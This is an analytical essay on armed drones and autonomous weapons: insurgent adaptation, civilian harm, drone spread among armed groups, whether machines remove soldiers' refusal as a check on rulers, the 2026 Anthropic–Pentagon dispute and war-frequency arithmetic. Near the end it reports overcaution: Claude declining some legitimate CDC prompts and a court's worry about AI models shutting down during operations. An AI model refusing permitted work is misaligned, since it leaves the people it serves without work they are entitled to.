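Tunnels hide fighters from cameras, but they take months to dig, tie the group to one place and can become traps. Families living above a tunnel may have had no say in it, but can lose their homes if the army flattens the district, as Israel's did in parts of Gaza.

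Fighters who live among residents are harder still to attack. Siboni and Tsipsis (2025) argue in *Urban Guerrilla Warfare Conducted by Terrorist Organizations* that urban guerrillas want a humanitarian crisis because it puts pressure on the state to make concessions. A group that thinks this way loses little when a strike kills its neighbours. Most groups are hurt by such strikes, though, because they need their neighbours to keep quiet, and people who blame the fighters for a strike may start giving information to the army.

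Haiti's gangs already face drone attacks by the security forces. In *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*, Amaya cites a Human Rights Watch count of at least 1,243 people killed in these attacks between March 2025 and January 2026. At least 43 were adults who reportedly did not belong to a gang, and 17 were children. Together they make up about 5 percent of the dead, but that is a minimum, because it is hard to establish afterwards who belonged to a gang. Paddy Ginn, an expert on organised crime interviewed by Amaya, warns that gangs can adapt by moving deeper into civilian areas. If they do, the same drones would kill more bystanders even if the security forces used them with as much care as before.

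The last response is to attack the drones on the ground. Even an autonomous drone needs somewhere to take off and people to fuel and repair it. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) describes repeated, coordinated jihadist assaults on military bases in West Africa as counterinsurgency missions increase. In January 2026, Islamic State fighters attacked the international airport and military airbase in Niamey, Niger's capital. Serwat, an analyst at ACLED, says reports conflict on whether the attackers used drones.

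Insurgents have hit aircraft and convoys with some success:

- In February 2025, Malian separatists used a surveillance drone in an operation that brought down an army helicopter, according to Lawfare.
- In April 2026, a drone over a Malian airfield narrowly missed a jet and hit three men identified as Russians, according to Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*.
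- That September, drone strikes opened an ambush on a convoy of Malian and Russian troops near Niono, before fighters attacked on the ground. Noude (2026), in *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones*, reports that at least four Russians died.

A large assault on a base is risky for insurgents because they have to gather in the open, where drones work best. It can be the least harmful response for civilians if the base is far from civilian sites. But civilians also rely on some targets. Niamey's airport serves passengers as well as the air force, and burning a fuel depot leaves a whole town short of fuel.

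### Would they kill civilians because they can't reach soldiers?

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist, makes a bleaker prediction in *Blood and robots* (2019). He starts from the idea that wars usually end when one side decides that continuing would hurt too much. A country that fights with robots loses only machines, which it can replace. It also reveals little about how committed it is, and its enemy may suspect that it joined the war only because it could fight without risking its soldiers' lives. If so, killing a few of its people might persuade it to leave. Gartzke's example is Somalia, where the United States withdrew after a warlord's men killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu.

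But when the robots' owner has no soldiers within reach, the weaker side has to inflict those deaths elsewhere. It "must choose between attacking non-combatants and defeat", Gartzke writes. Some groups would accept defeat or a compromise, and some disputes would never become wars. More determined groups would move into cities, prolong the war, and attack the stronger side's leaders, supply lines, allies and eventually civilians. Heyns gave a similar warning in 2013.

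Gartzke was writing mainly about remotely piloted weapons, but his argument works the same way whether a pilot or a program chooses the target. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues apply it to autonomous weapons in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024). Even on the generous assumption that these weapons would harm no more civilians than soldiers do, they expect armies with few people on the battlefield to provoke terrorism and assassination. Better software would not prevent this, because the enemy would still have few soldiers to attack. They therefore recommend that armies keep a significant number of people on the battlefield, an uncomfortable remedy because it protects civilians partly by exposing soldiers to attack.

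Most of the evidence comes from Pakistan. In *The drawbacks of drones*, Gartzke and Walsh (2022) found that American strikes that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities. They argue that the strikes drove militants from the mountains into unfamiliar cities where the government was stronger, so the militants turned to easier targets. *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, a working paper, used much the same method as Mahmood and Jetter, but with cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base in place of wind. It found that strikes in North Waziristan caused a large short-term rise in suicide attacks across the country.

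Gartzke and Walsh also found that civilian deaths from drone strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism. This appears to conflict with Kress and Szechtman's model, in which such deaths drive recruitment. Both could be right if recruits take years to become dangerous, or if they join the fighting in the mountains rather than bombing cities.

Other research on Pakistan suggests the opposite. Attacks fell where the drones flew, and CISAC's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* concludes that the strikes weakened both al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban, although the strikes also harmed civilians. A badly weakened group may kill fewer civilians even if it wants to kill more.

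None of this quite tests Gartzke's prediction, because the militants mostly killed Pakistanis, not the Americans who owned the drones, and they still had plenty of Pakistani soldiers to attack. Gartzke and Walsh found that attacks on government targets did not fall, so the militants seem to have attacked civilians as well as soldiers, not instead of them.

A closer test is whether countries that get armed drones suffer more terrorism themselves. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, examined all eighteen countries that had such drones between 2001 and 2019, and found that their drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism. Some governments may have bought drones when terrorism was at its worst and about to decline anyway. None of the eighteen had replaced its soldiers with machines, so the situation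 Gartzke describes has not yet arisen. Still, if drones strongly encouraged attacks on their owners' citizens, there would probably have been some sign of it by 2019.

The prediction fits foreign interventions better than civil wars. A distant power can keep all its people at home, but a government fighting its own rebels has police officers, judges, tax collectors and off-duty soldiers all over the country, and insurgents can target them instead of the general public. Many insurgent groups also have a reason to limit attacks on the people around them, because they hope to rule them. Gartzke notes that insurgents facing drones often still have to fight local opponents in the old way.

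A foreign power that sends robots to help such a government may therefore move the danger onto its local allies. Irregular forces can reach a village policeman more easily than the foreign power's own citizens, who are far away.

### Which armed groups have drones?

Gartzke's prediction also assumes that the weaker side cannot strike back at the bases from which the stronger side fights. Cheap drones have made that assumption less reliable. Goxho (2026) argues that drones have let armed groups fight from a distance too, which was once a Western advantage.

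ACLED counted 469 armed groups outside government control that had used drones in at least one attack in the five years to 2025, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Some may have done so only once. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* that more than 90 percent of the attacks occur in the Middle East and North Africa. The number of attacks elsewhere is rising quickly.

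| Armed groups | Period | Drone attacks or armed-drone events recorded by ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 187 |
| JNIM and Mali's separatists together | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 235 |
| Islamic State West Africa Province | 2024 to November 2026 | 15 |
| Colombian groups | 2023 | 1 |
| Colombian groups | 2024 | 38 |
| Colombian groups | 2025 | 149 |
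| Latin America as a whole | 2018 to August 2026 | About 670 |

In an early attack in September 2023, a JNIM quadcopter dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded. Corey-Boulet and colleagues report that the group still mostly drops explosives from drones, but that in 2026 it used more drones that dive into their targets. Its separatist allies, now called the Azawad Liberation Front, learned faster. Their spokesman said Ukrainians had trained them on a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, and they first used attack drones about ten months later, against Malian and Russian troops. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the region.

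Colombia's defence ministry counts more drone attacks than ACLED, with none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). By 2025 almost all the major armed groups there were thought to have armed drones. Many of the attacks happen in rural towns near coca fields or smuggling routes. Amaya quotes a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that drone attacks "fall disproportionately on civilians" and probably helped to drive more than 54,000 people from their homes in Catatumbo, near the Venezuelan border.

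Mexican cartels have attacked with drones for at least five or six years. In Sinaloa and Michoacán they use them mainly against each other, to control territory. The Mexican navy and defence ministry say they have seized more drones over the past year, and the army has placed 165 counter-drone systems along the northern border. Over 480 of the Latin American events in the table, more than 72 percent, took place after the start of 2025.

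These groups show no general shift from attacking soldiers to attacking civilians. The Islamic State's West African branch has used its attack drones mostly in clashes with Nigeria's army, and the best-known strikes in Mali hit troops and aircraft. The Colombian attacks are more worrying because civilians suffer so much, but Gartzke's argument can't explain this, since Colombia's soldiers have not left the battlefield. Control of coca-growing areas and smuggling routes is a likelier reason.

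### Would they get autonomous weapons?

Nobody has publicly verified a case of an armed group using an autonomous weapon. Siboni and Tsipsis write that guerrillas already use AI to pilot autonomous drones, but they give no example of an attack. The Irregular Warfare Initiative calls "cheap autonomy" the coming default tool of irregular forces, yet its examples include fibre-optic and cartel drones, which people usually fly. Reports of "swarm" attacks in Colombia don't prove autonomy either, because several pilots can attack together. As of September 2026, the experts Amaya consulted knew of no case of organised crime in Latin America using even a piloted drone that dives into its target.

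One reason is that these groups have had little need for autonomy. Their pilots are cheap, and many of their targets, such as bases and fuel depots, don't move. Jamming is becoming a problem for some groups, but Mali's separatists have responded by using piloted fibre-optic drones.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons argued in 2019 that terrorists would struggle to get military targeting software because armies build it into their own special hardware. They pointed out that Syrian insurgents did not use the American army's command software. They have been right so far, in that no armed group is publicly known to have used stolen targeting software. But they also admitted that terrorists could adapt civilian technology instead, and this has turned out to matter much more. Even armies now build weapons from commercial parts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that Russia's Lancet, a loitering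 munition, tracks its targets with an Nvidia computer module. The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia carried a newer one.

Armed groups have been quick to adopt commercial technology. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the spread of drones among armed groups in Myanmar to widely available components and openly shared knowledge. Expertise also spreads when trained people move. The Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its West African branches about drones, and Mexican cartels have sought help from former Colombian soldiers. The Irregular Warfare Initiative has warned that drone operators trained in Ukraine could go to work for criminals.

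Targeting software would spread more easily than piloting skill, because anyone who has a working program can copy it, while a pilot can teach only so many students at once. The first armed group to get a reliable program might therefore share it with its allies within days. A group could also get the software from a foreign government, as the Kargu-2 came to Libya from Turkey, and would then not need engineers who understood it.

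Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the worldwide spread of autonomous weapons inevitable and restrictions on AI hardware futile. They are probably right about crude weapons in small numbers, because the computer for such a weapon costs a few hundred dollars, fits in a pocket and has thousands of civilian uses. It is less clear that they are right about large numbers, since a government is more likely to notice an order for 20,000 computers.

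Attack drones reached the separatists in Mali about a year after they became common in Ukraine. Terminal guidance is now common in Ukraine too, and ASIS International's *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates* says machine vision in the last phase is making strikes there more effective. This guidance will probably reach armed groups next, if it hasn't already. Weapons that choose their own targets may take longer, partly because even Ukraine's army seems to have used them very little.

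### Do cheap drones help the weaker side?

Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, thinks easier access to drones has given armed groups an advantage over African governments. The usual argument is that drones cost far less than the equipment they destroy. If a drone costs $500 and only one in a hundred destroys a $5 million helicopter, the insurgents spend $50,000 for each helicopter, a hundredth of what the government loses. The government also has to protect every airfield, depot and convoy, while the insurgents can attack whichever is worst defended.

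But governments can buy cheap drones too, and usually far more of them. Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million first-person-view drones in a single year. At that rate, it would take about forty minutes to supply one drone for each of JNIM's 187 attacks in three years. Mali's government is much poorer than Ukraine's, but Russia backs it. In July 2026 Mali's army used long-range Shahed-136-type drones, which Diarra (2026), in *Russian-Made Shahed-136 Drones Hit Africa’s Sahel Conflict*, describes as Russian-made. Larger drones also favour governments. Kurtz and colleagues point out that before African governments could buy these aircraft, few had air forces that could give them an edge over insurgents.

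Autonomy would probably make money matter more. A group with ten pilots can attack with about ten drones at a time, even if it has a thousand in a warehouse. If the drones need no pilots, the group can launch as many as it can afford, but so can the government, which usually has more money.

Yet the insurgents' targets would be easier for software to recognise. Parked jets, fuel tanks and armoured trucks are distinctive, while the government's software would have to pick out a fighter dressed as a farmer. If both sides had equally good technology, the government would have more drones, but each insurgent drone would be more likely to find the right target. This makes autonomous weapons most useful to insurgents who want to wear a government down, provided they can get the drones close to its bases.

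Insurgents find it harder to hide from autonomous weapons when they start to win. To govern a town they need checkpoints, offices and trucks, which software can recognise as easily as the army's. In April 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front held a parade two days after it said it had retaken the city of Kidal. A government with enough autonomous drones could easily have found the fighters that day, though its software might not have distinguished them from the spectators.

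## Would governments turn them on their own people?

A ruler who wants to crush a mass protest needs thousands of people to do it, and some of them may refuse. According to the obedience argument, replacing them with autonomous weapons would eliminate that risk, which is one of the few checks on rulers who ignore elections and courts. Human Rights Watch made a short version of this argument in 2012.

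Suppose a president orders a brigade of 3,000 soldiers to clear a square. Many of them have friends or relatives in the crowd. Some will call in sick or fire over people's heads, and a few may change sides. Each soldier watches the others, because it is dangerous to refuse alone or to be the last one shooting for a president who is about to fall. Once refusals start, they can spread quickly. A president who knows this may never give the order, so the risk of refusal can protect the crowd even when nobody disobeys. If machines did the shooting, the president would need only the people who run them to obey, and the order would be much safer to give.

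*Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even Hitler had to convince people to follow him, whereas a tyrant with enough combat drones would not have to worry about a mutiny. Remotely piloted drones reduce the risk of mutiny less than autonomous ones, because a pilot can still see the crowd on screen and refuse to fire.

### When soldiers refuse

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a region. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute this partly to soldiers and police being more willing to abandon a ruler when the crowd is large, varied and unarmed. Campaigns that won over part of the security forces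 succeeded far more often, though this may be partly because soldiers desert rulers who are already losing.

Rulers have long tried to avoid such desertions by choosing their soldiers carefully. Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared three of the 2011 uprisings in *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013). Egypt's army declined to fire on the crowds, and President Hosni Mubarak fell. Bahrain's Sunni royal family had filled its forces with Sunnis, many of them recruited abroad, and they obeyed orders to suppress a mostly Shia crowd. In Syria many conscripts deserted, but units dominated by the president's own Alawite minority stayed loyal. An autonomous weapon would have even less in common with the crowd than a foreign recruit does.

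Even without autonomous weapons, governments have also become better at surviving protests. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65 percent in the 1990s. Chenoweth partly blamed the movements themselves, which had become smaller and relied too much on street demonstrations.

Sudan's uprising supports both the obedience argument and the main objection to it. Protests over the price of bread began in the town of Atbara in December 2018 and grew into a movement to remove Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for almost thirty years. On 6 April 2019 a crowd began a sit-in outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum. Over the next few nights, security agents tried to drive the protesters off with gunfire. Some soldiers and junior officers sheltered the protesters and fired back, and several soldiers died. On 11 April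 the generals deposed al-Bashir.

During Sudan's 2019 uprising, some soldiers sheltered protesters, which autonomous weapons would not have done. But the weapons might still not have kept Omar al-Bashir in power, because the generals who deposed him would probably have controlled them.

Less than eight weeks later, on 3 June, the Rapid Support Forces and other units attacked the same sit-in. A Sudanese doctors' group counted more than a hundred dead. The soldiers' refusal to shoot in April had brought down the previous ruler, but the new rulers had found men who would. Many of the RSF's fighters came from Darfur, hundreds of kilometres away, where they had fought rebels and villagers.

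### Rulers usually find willing killers

Some defenders of autonomous weapons reply that machines would have changed little, because the worst governments in history seldom ran short of people to do their killing. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, provides good evidence for this. It describes a battalion of German reserve policemen whose commander sent them to kill the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942, but offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men stepped forward at once. Others dropped out during the day, but the battalion still shot about 1,500 people.

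But the policemen at Józefów were killing foreigners whom their government had taught them to despise. A commenter on *Near-Term Risk* argues that soldiers who commit atrocities abroad see their victims as the enemy, which is much harder when the victims are their own countrymen. Autonomous weapons would therefore make the most difference when a large part of the population that soldiers come from turns against the ruler, and the least when the ruler persecutes a hated minority, because rulers can find volunteers for that.

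Fighters who are willing to kill for a ruler also have ambitions of their own. Al-Bashir had built up the RSF partly to protect himself from his own army, but its leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, helped to depose him and later went to war with the army. A ruler with plenty of loyal gunmen might still prefer machines, because machines have no ambition to gain wealth or take his place.

The people who control autonomous weapons might turn them against the ruler. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. Autonomous weapons could protect a dictator from an uprising while making it easier for a few officers with the passwords to overthrow him, because those officers would no longer have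 to persuade any regiments to join them.

### Crimes that nobody ordered

Soldiers also commit crimes beyond their orders. Another commenter on *Near-Term Risk* points out that a drone may kill people very effectively but will not rape them or torture them out of boredom, which is a real advantage. Dara Kay Cohen found in *Rape during Civil War* (2016) that armed groups that recruited fighters by force were more likely to commit widespread rape, apparently because the rapes bonded men who did not know or trust each other. Machines do not need to bond and, as Arkin argues, would not take revenge.

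Autonomous weapons offer less of an advantage when a government is controlling a population than when it is bombing one. Soldiers still have to search homes, make arrests and guard prisoners, and those jobs give them many opportunities for rape and torture. A government that wants its people to fear rape can also keep sending men instead of autonomous weapons.

The same commenter suggests keeping a permanent record of every order an autonomous weapon receives and every major step in its decisions. A court could learn far more from such a record than from a frightened conscript. But the government would hold the record, while a conscript could flee abroad and talk about what happened.

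### An army with fewer people

Automation could also weaken a ruler. The crew of an artillery gun or a warship can pick up rifles and guard the presidential palace. An army that automates its heavy weapons may have too few people left to hold back demonstrators, which an automatic anti-aircraft gun cannot do.

This is plausible for an army that has automated to fight other states. But rulers who fear a revolt rely mainly on riot police, presidential guards and militias, and they can keep those forces while automating the artillery. They can also buy machines designed for use in streets.

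The number of people needed to run such machines matters more. Imagine a government that wants 1,000 armed machines in its capital at all times. With one pilot for each machine and three shifts a day, it needs 3,000 pilots. If the machines choose their own targets and one person supervises ten of them, it needs 300 supervisors. Adding 200 mechanics in both cases brings the totals to 3,200 and 500. A government with 50,000 soldiers and police could fill those 500 jobs from its most loyal 1 percent, provided they were also competent.

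But each of these people could do more damage than a soldier. If 2 percent of 5,000 soldiers refuse to fire, 4,900 still will. Suppose 20 engineers can change the machines' software, and each has a 2 percent chance of sabotaging it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three, and that engineer might stop every machine in the city. The government could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each change, or by hiring foreign engineers with no family in the crowd. If it buys the software from a foreign supplier, the supplier's government may be able to cut it off.

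This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but soldiers refuse in groups, after hearing that the next barracks has joined the protesters. Replacing soldiers with machines would stop refusals from spreading this way. A ruler would swap the risk of a mass mutiny, which usually comes with some warning, for a smaller risk of sudden sabotage by a few specialists.

It also takes many people to build the weapons, though commenters on *Near-Term Risk* disagreed about the number. One thought a system of drones that return fire would need the labour of thousands, while another objected that hobbyists had built autonomous paintball guns on small budgets. The number of factory workers matters little to the obedience argument, because most of them would finish their work, possibly in another country, long before anyone ordered an attack on a crowd, and would have no work left to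 refuse.

### What police already use

Police have killed with a robot at least once. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and held out in a college building. Police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying about a pound of explosive and detonated the explosive beside him. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry.

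Governments have used drones and remotely operated guns against protesters, mostly to deliver tear gas. Israeli forces dropped it from drones on Palestinians at the Gaza fence in 2018. In 2022, at the Al-Aroub refugee camp in the West Bank, Israel installed remotely operated guns that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps the guns follow a target, but soldiers operate them. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers who were marching towards Delhi. Some of the farmers flew kites to tangle the drones' rotors.

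Only the American and Indian cases involve a government acting against its own citizens. Haiti's government has gone much further with its explosive drones, but against armed gangs. As far as outsiders know, people chose the targets in all these cases.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, extends the case against autonomous weapons from war to policing. It warns that people may stay away from peaceful protests if they fear that a machine will attack them arbitrarily. Nobody has yet used such a weapon on a crowd, but this effect seems likely. The fear would also be useful to a ruler, who might be able to disperse a protest without firing by placing an armed machine nearby.

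Governments have little technical reason to use autonomous weapons against protesters. Protesters rarely have jammers that could cut a pilot's link to a drone, a crowd in a square is easy to find, and police can use tear gas without picking out individuals. A police force short of officers might want one person to supervise many machines. Otherwise, a government that bought autonomous weapons for crowd control would probably do so because it did not trust its pilots to obey orders.

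### Could the machines be built to refuse?

Engineers could try to build weapons that refuse unlawful orders, or that never attack the country's own people. In some ways such a machine would be a better safeguard than a soldier, since nobody could frighten or bribe it.

To refuse an unlawful order, an autonomous weapon would first have to recognise it. A commander who wants to shoot demonstrators is unlikely to describe them that way. The commander might give a location and say that armed terrorists are gathering there, and the software would have to determine whether this was true.

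A simpler method is to program the weapon not to work inside the country's borders, much as Schmitt and Thurnher suggested programming boundaries to keep weapons in empty places. A democracy that expects to fight only abroad could accept this rule, but a government fighting a civil war could not, because all its enemies are inside the border. The countries that most need this safeguard are therefore the least likely to adopt it.

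Any such rule also depends on who controls the software. A dictator can order a version without it, and an elected government may not want it either. In 2026 the United States government and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went to court after a dispute over whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its software.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

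The company gave different reasons for the two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI is not reliable enough for them. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. His point about judgement is close to the obedience argument, although he was writing about mistakes in war, not a president ordering an attack on Americans.

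His objection to surveillance was more directly about domestic power. American agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Surveillance used to need many willing people too. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 residents, and many informers. Even without armed robots, software that reads messages and tracks movements could replace much of that staff.

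The San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or use autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The department objected to letting a company set the limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the institute's argument in support of the government, which is that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier that can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A senior official also told the court that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception.

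This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. It is less reassuring to someone who fears the president will misuse the weapons, because the president would also decide what is lawful, at least until a court intervened. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) notes that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped a requirement about the judgement operators of autonomous weapons must be able to exercise.

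On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and declared it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws to make the designation.

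The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026), the majority found it reasonable to blacklist the company after it refused to allow these uses, citing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

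On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former officials (Vincent 2026, DefenseScoop). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, but it had not yet decided. The Pentagon had meanwhile planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

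The appeals court's worry is a problem for anyone who hopes to build weapons that refuse unlawful orders. Commanders see a weapon that can refuse orders as one that may fail in battle, and software that can refuse will sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude would not answer some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Few people would object to that fix, but a government could ask for the same kind of change for worse reasons.

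Anthropic's two limits were also much weaker than a built-in refusal because, as Judge Lin found, they existed only in the contract. Once the military has a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what people ask it. A government willing to break the contract could have used Claude for either prohibited purpose, and Anthropic might never have found out.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only partly restrain the government. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI supplier it likes, and Hegseth had told the company that many others had never raised such concerns. A supplier's refusal, like a soldier's, matters much more if others refuse too. It may hardly matter for armed machines, because a gun that fires at a crowd does not need a model like Claude. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia did not need one either.

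## Would they make interventions and civil wars more frequent?

Voters object when soldiers die, which can restrain a government from going to war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons weaken this restraint, including when a strong state attacks a weak one. The attacker loses machines instead of people, so its leaders face less opposition from voters for starting the war. More frequent wars could raise total deaths even if each war killed fewer people. Better autonomous weapons would weaken the restraint further, since they would let an army keep more of its soldiers at home.

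Soldiers and the reporters who travel with them are also witnesses. With fewer people on the battlefield, a government can more easily hide how a war is going. Its leaders may also not hear about a weapon's failures, and may then expect too much of it in the next war.

Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, objects that if we oppose autonomous weapons because keeping soldiers alive makes war easier to start, we should oppose body armour and medics too. The comparison is fair, but body armour and medics only reduce a country's losses, so voters still have some reason to ask what the war is for. Autonomous weapons could bring those losses close to zero.

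A stronger objection, which also applies to Heyns's similar argument, is that little of this depends on autonomy. Bogosian points out that banning only autonomous weapons would leave most of the temptation in place, because governments could still use remotely piloted ones. Autonomy matters when pilots are scarce. A state with a few dozen crews can bomb a weak country from a distance, but holding its roads and towns without soldiers might take thousands of machines, more than the state could find pilots for. Autonomous weapons would mainly let a government fight more kinds of wars without risking many of its people.

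### How many extra wars would cancel the lives saved?

Defenders of autonomous weapons have answered by calculating how much more frequent wars would have to become before total deaths rose. They assume that both sides replace all their soldiers with machines, and that the machines kill as many civilians as the soldiers did. If half of the people who die in wars now are civilians, each war would then kill half as many people, so the number of wars would have to more than double. If three quarters are civilians, an increase of more than a third would be enough. The defenders think even that is unlikely, because governments have many reasons to avoid war besides losing soldiers.

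The argument that replacing soldiers with machines would save lives works best for wars between armies. In the Falklands War of 1982, three of the roughly 900 dead were civilians. But insurgents will not replace all their fighters with machines, and a foreign army's own losses are often a small part of the total. In the Iraq War, by the figures the argument's defenders use, about 4,800 coalition troops, 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 civilians died. If the coalition had sent only machines and nothing else had changed, the other 135,000 people would still have died.

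If machines prevent a share s of the deaths in each war, total deaths return to their original level when the number of wars rises by a fraction s / (1 − s). The last row of the table shows a hypothetical civil war in which government soldiers make up a fifth of the dead.

| War | Who uses machines | Deaths avoided | Extra wars that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the dead are civilians | Both sides | 50% | 100% |
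| Three quarters are civilians | Both sides | 25% | 33% |
| Iraq | Coalition only | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Imaginary civil war | Government only | 20% | 25% |

For wars like the one in Iraq, one extra war for every 28 would be enough to offset the lives saved by automation. Automation could save more lives in a civil war, where the government's own soldiers die in larger numbers.

The calculation makes the large assumption that each war stays as deadly as before for everyone else. If machines had caused 3.6 percent more deaths among Iraqis, that would have cancelled the gain even without any extra wars. If they had spared a tenth of the civilians who were killed, they would have saved 10,000 people, more than twice the coalition's losses. The death toll in such a war therefore depends much more on how an army uses its machines than on saving the soldiers they replace. The figures also leave out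 the wounded and people who die later from disease or hunger.

The sum also counts every additional war as a loss, although some interventions may save more people than they kill. The United States was reluctant to act against the genocide in Rwanda in 1994 partly because it had just lost soldiers in Somalia. It might have been more willing to intervene if it could have sent autonomous weapons instead. But the killers lived among their victims, and the weapons would have had trouble telling them apart. The weapons might have done more good guarding the churches and stadiums where people had taken refuge than attacking the killers.

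Bogosian also calculated that if half of war deaths are civilians, robots raise total deaths only if governments count the difference between losing soldiers and losing equally capable machines as more than a third of everything they lose in a war. Bogosian thought total deaths could rise or fall, but expected worse results in foreign interventions than in wars of national security. This makes sense because a country that intervenes far away seldom risks its own cities or territory, so its soldiers' lives are a larger share of what it stands to lose. Machines would therefore reduce a government's losses most in foreign interventions, which are also the wars where they would save the smallest share of lives.

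### Do voters support more wars when machines fight them?

Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested the idea on more than 3,000 Americans recruited online. Each person read an invented news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and it had one of four aims, such as fighting terrorists or saving a foreign government from violent overthrow by internal opponents. About 300 people read each of the twelve versions.

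Drones received more support than ground troops for all four aims, but the difference was small, roughly the same as that between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular. Of the four aims, people were most willing to support fighting terrorists.

In 2022 about 5,500 people in Italy, Poland and Germany read versions of a story in which their own country attacked al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. On a seven-point scale, support for the attack averaged 3.77 with paratroopers and 4.00 with drones. It rose only to 4.06 when the story added that drones put none of the country's soldiers at risk. Reminding readers that drone strikes had often killed civilians lowered support by more than a point.

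Even the small effect of drones on support may not come from the soldiers' safety. People who read that a government has chosen drones may infer things about the conflict itself, such as how dangerous it would be for troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three further experiments in which the weather determined whether the army used drones or ground troops. Support did not differ between the two. In real conflicts, governments make this choice themselves, so drones could still sway voters by making a war look small and manageable. But the simpler argument that voters approve of a war because their soldiers are safe looks weaker than it did in 2015.

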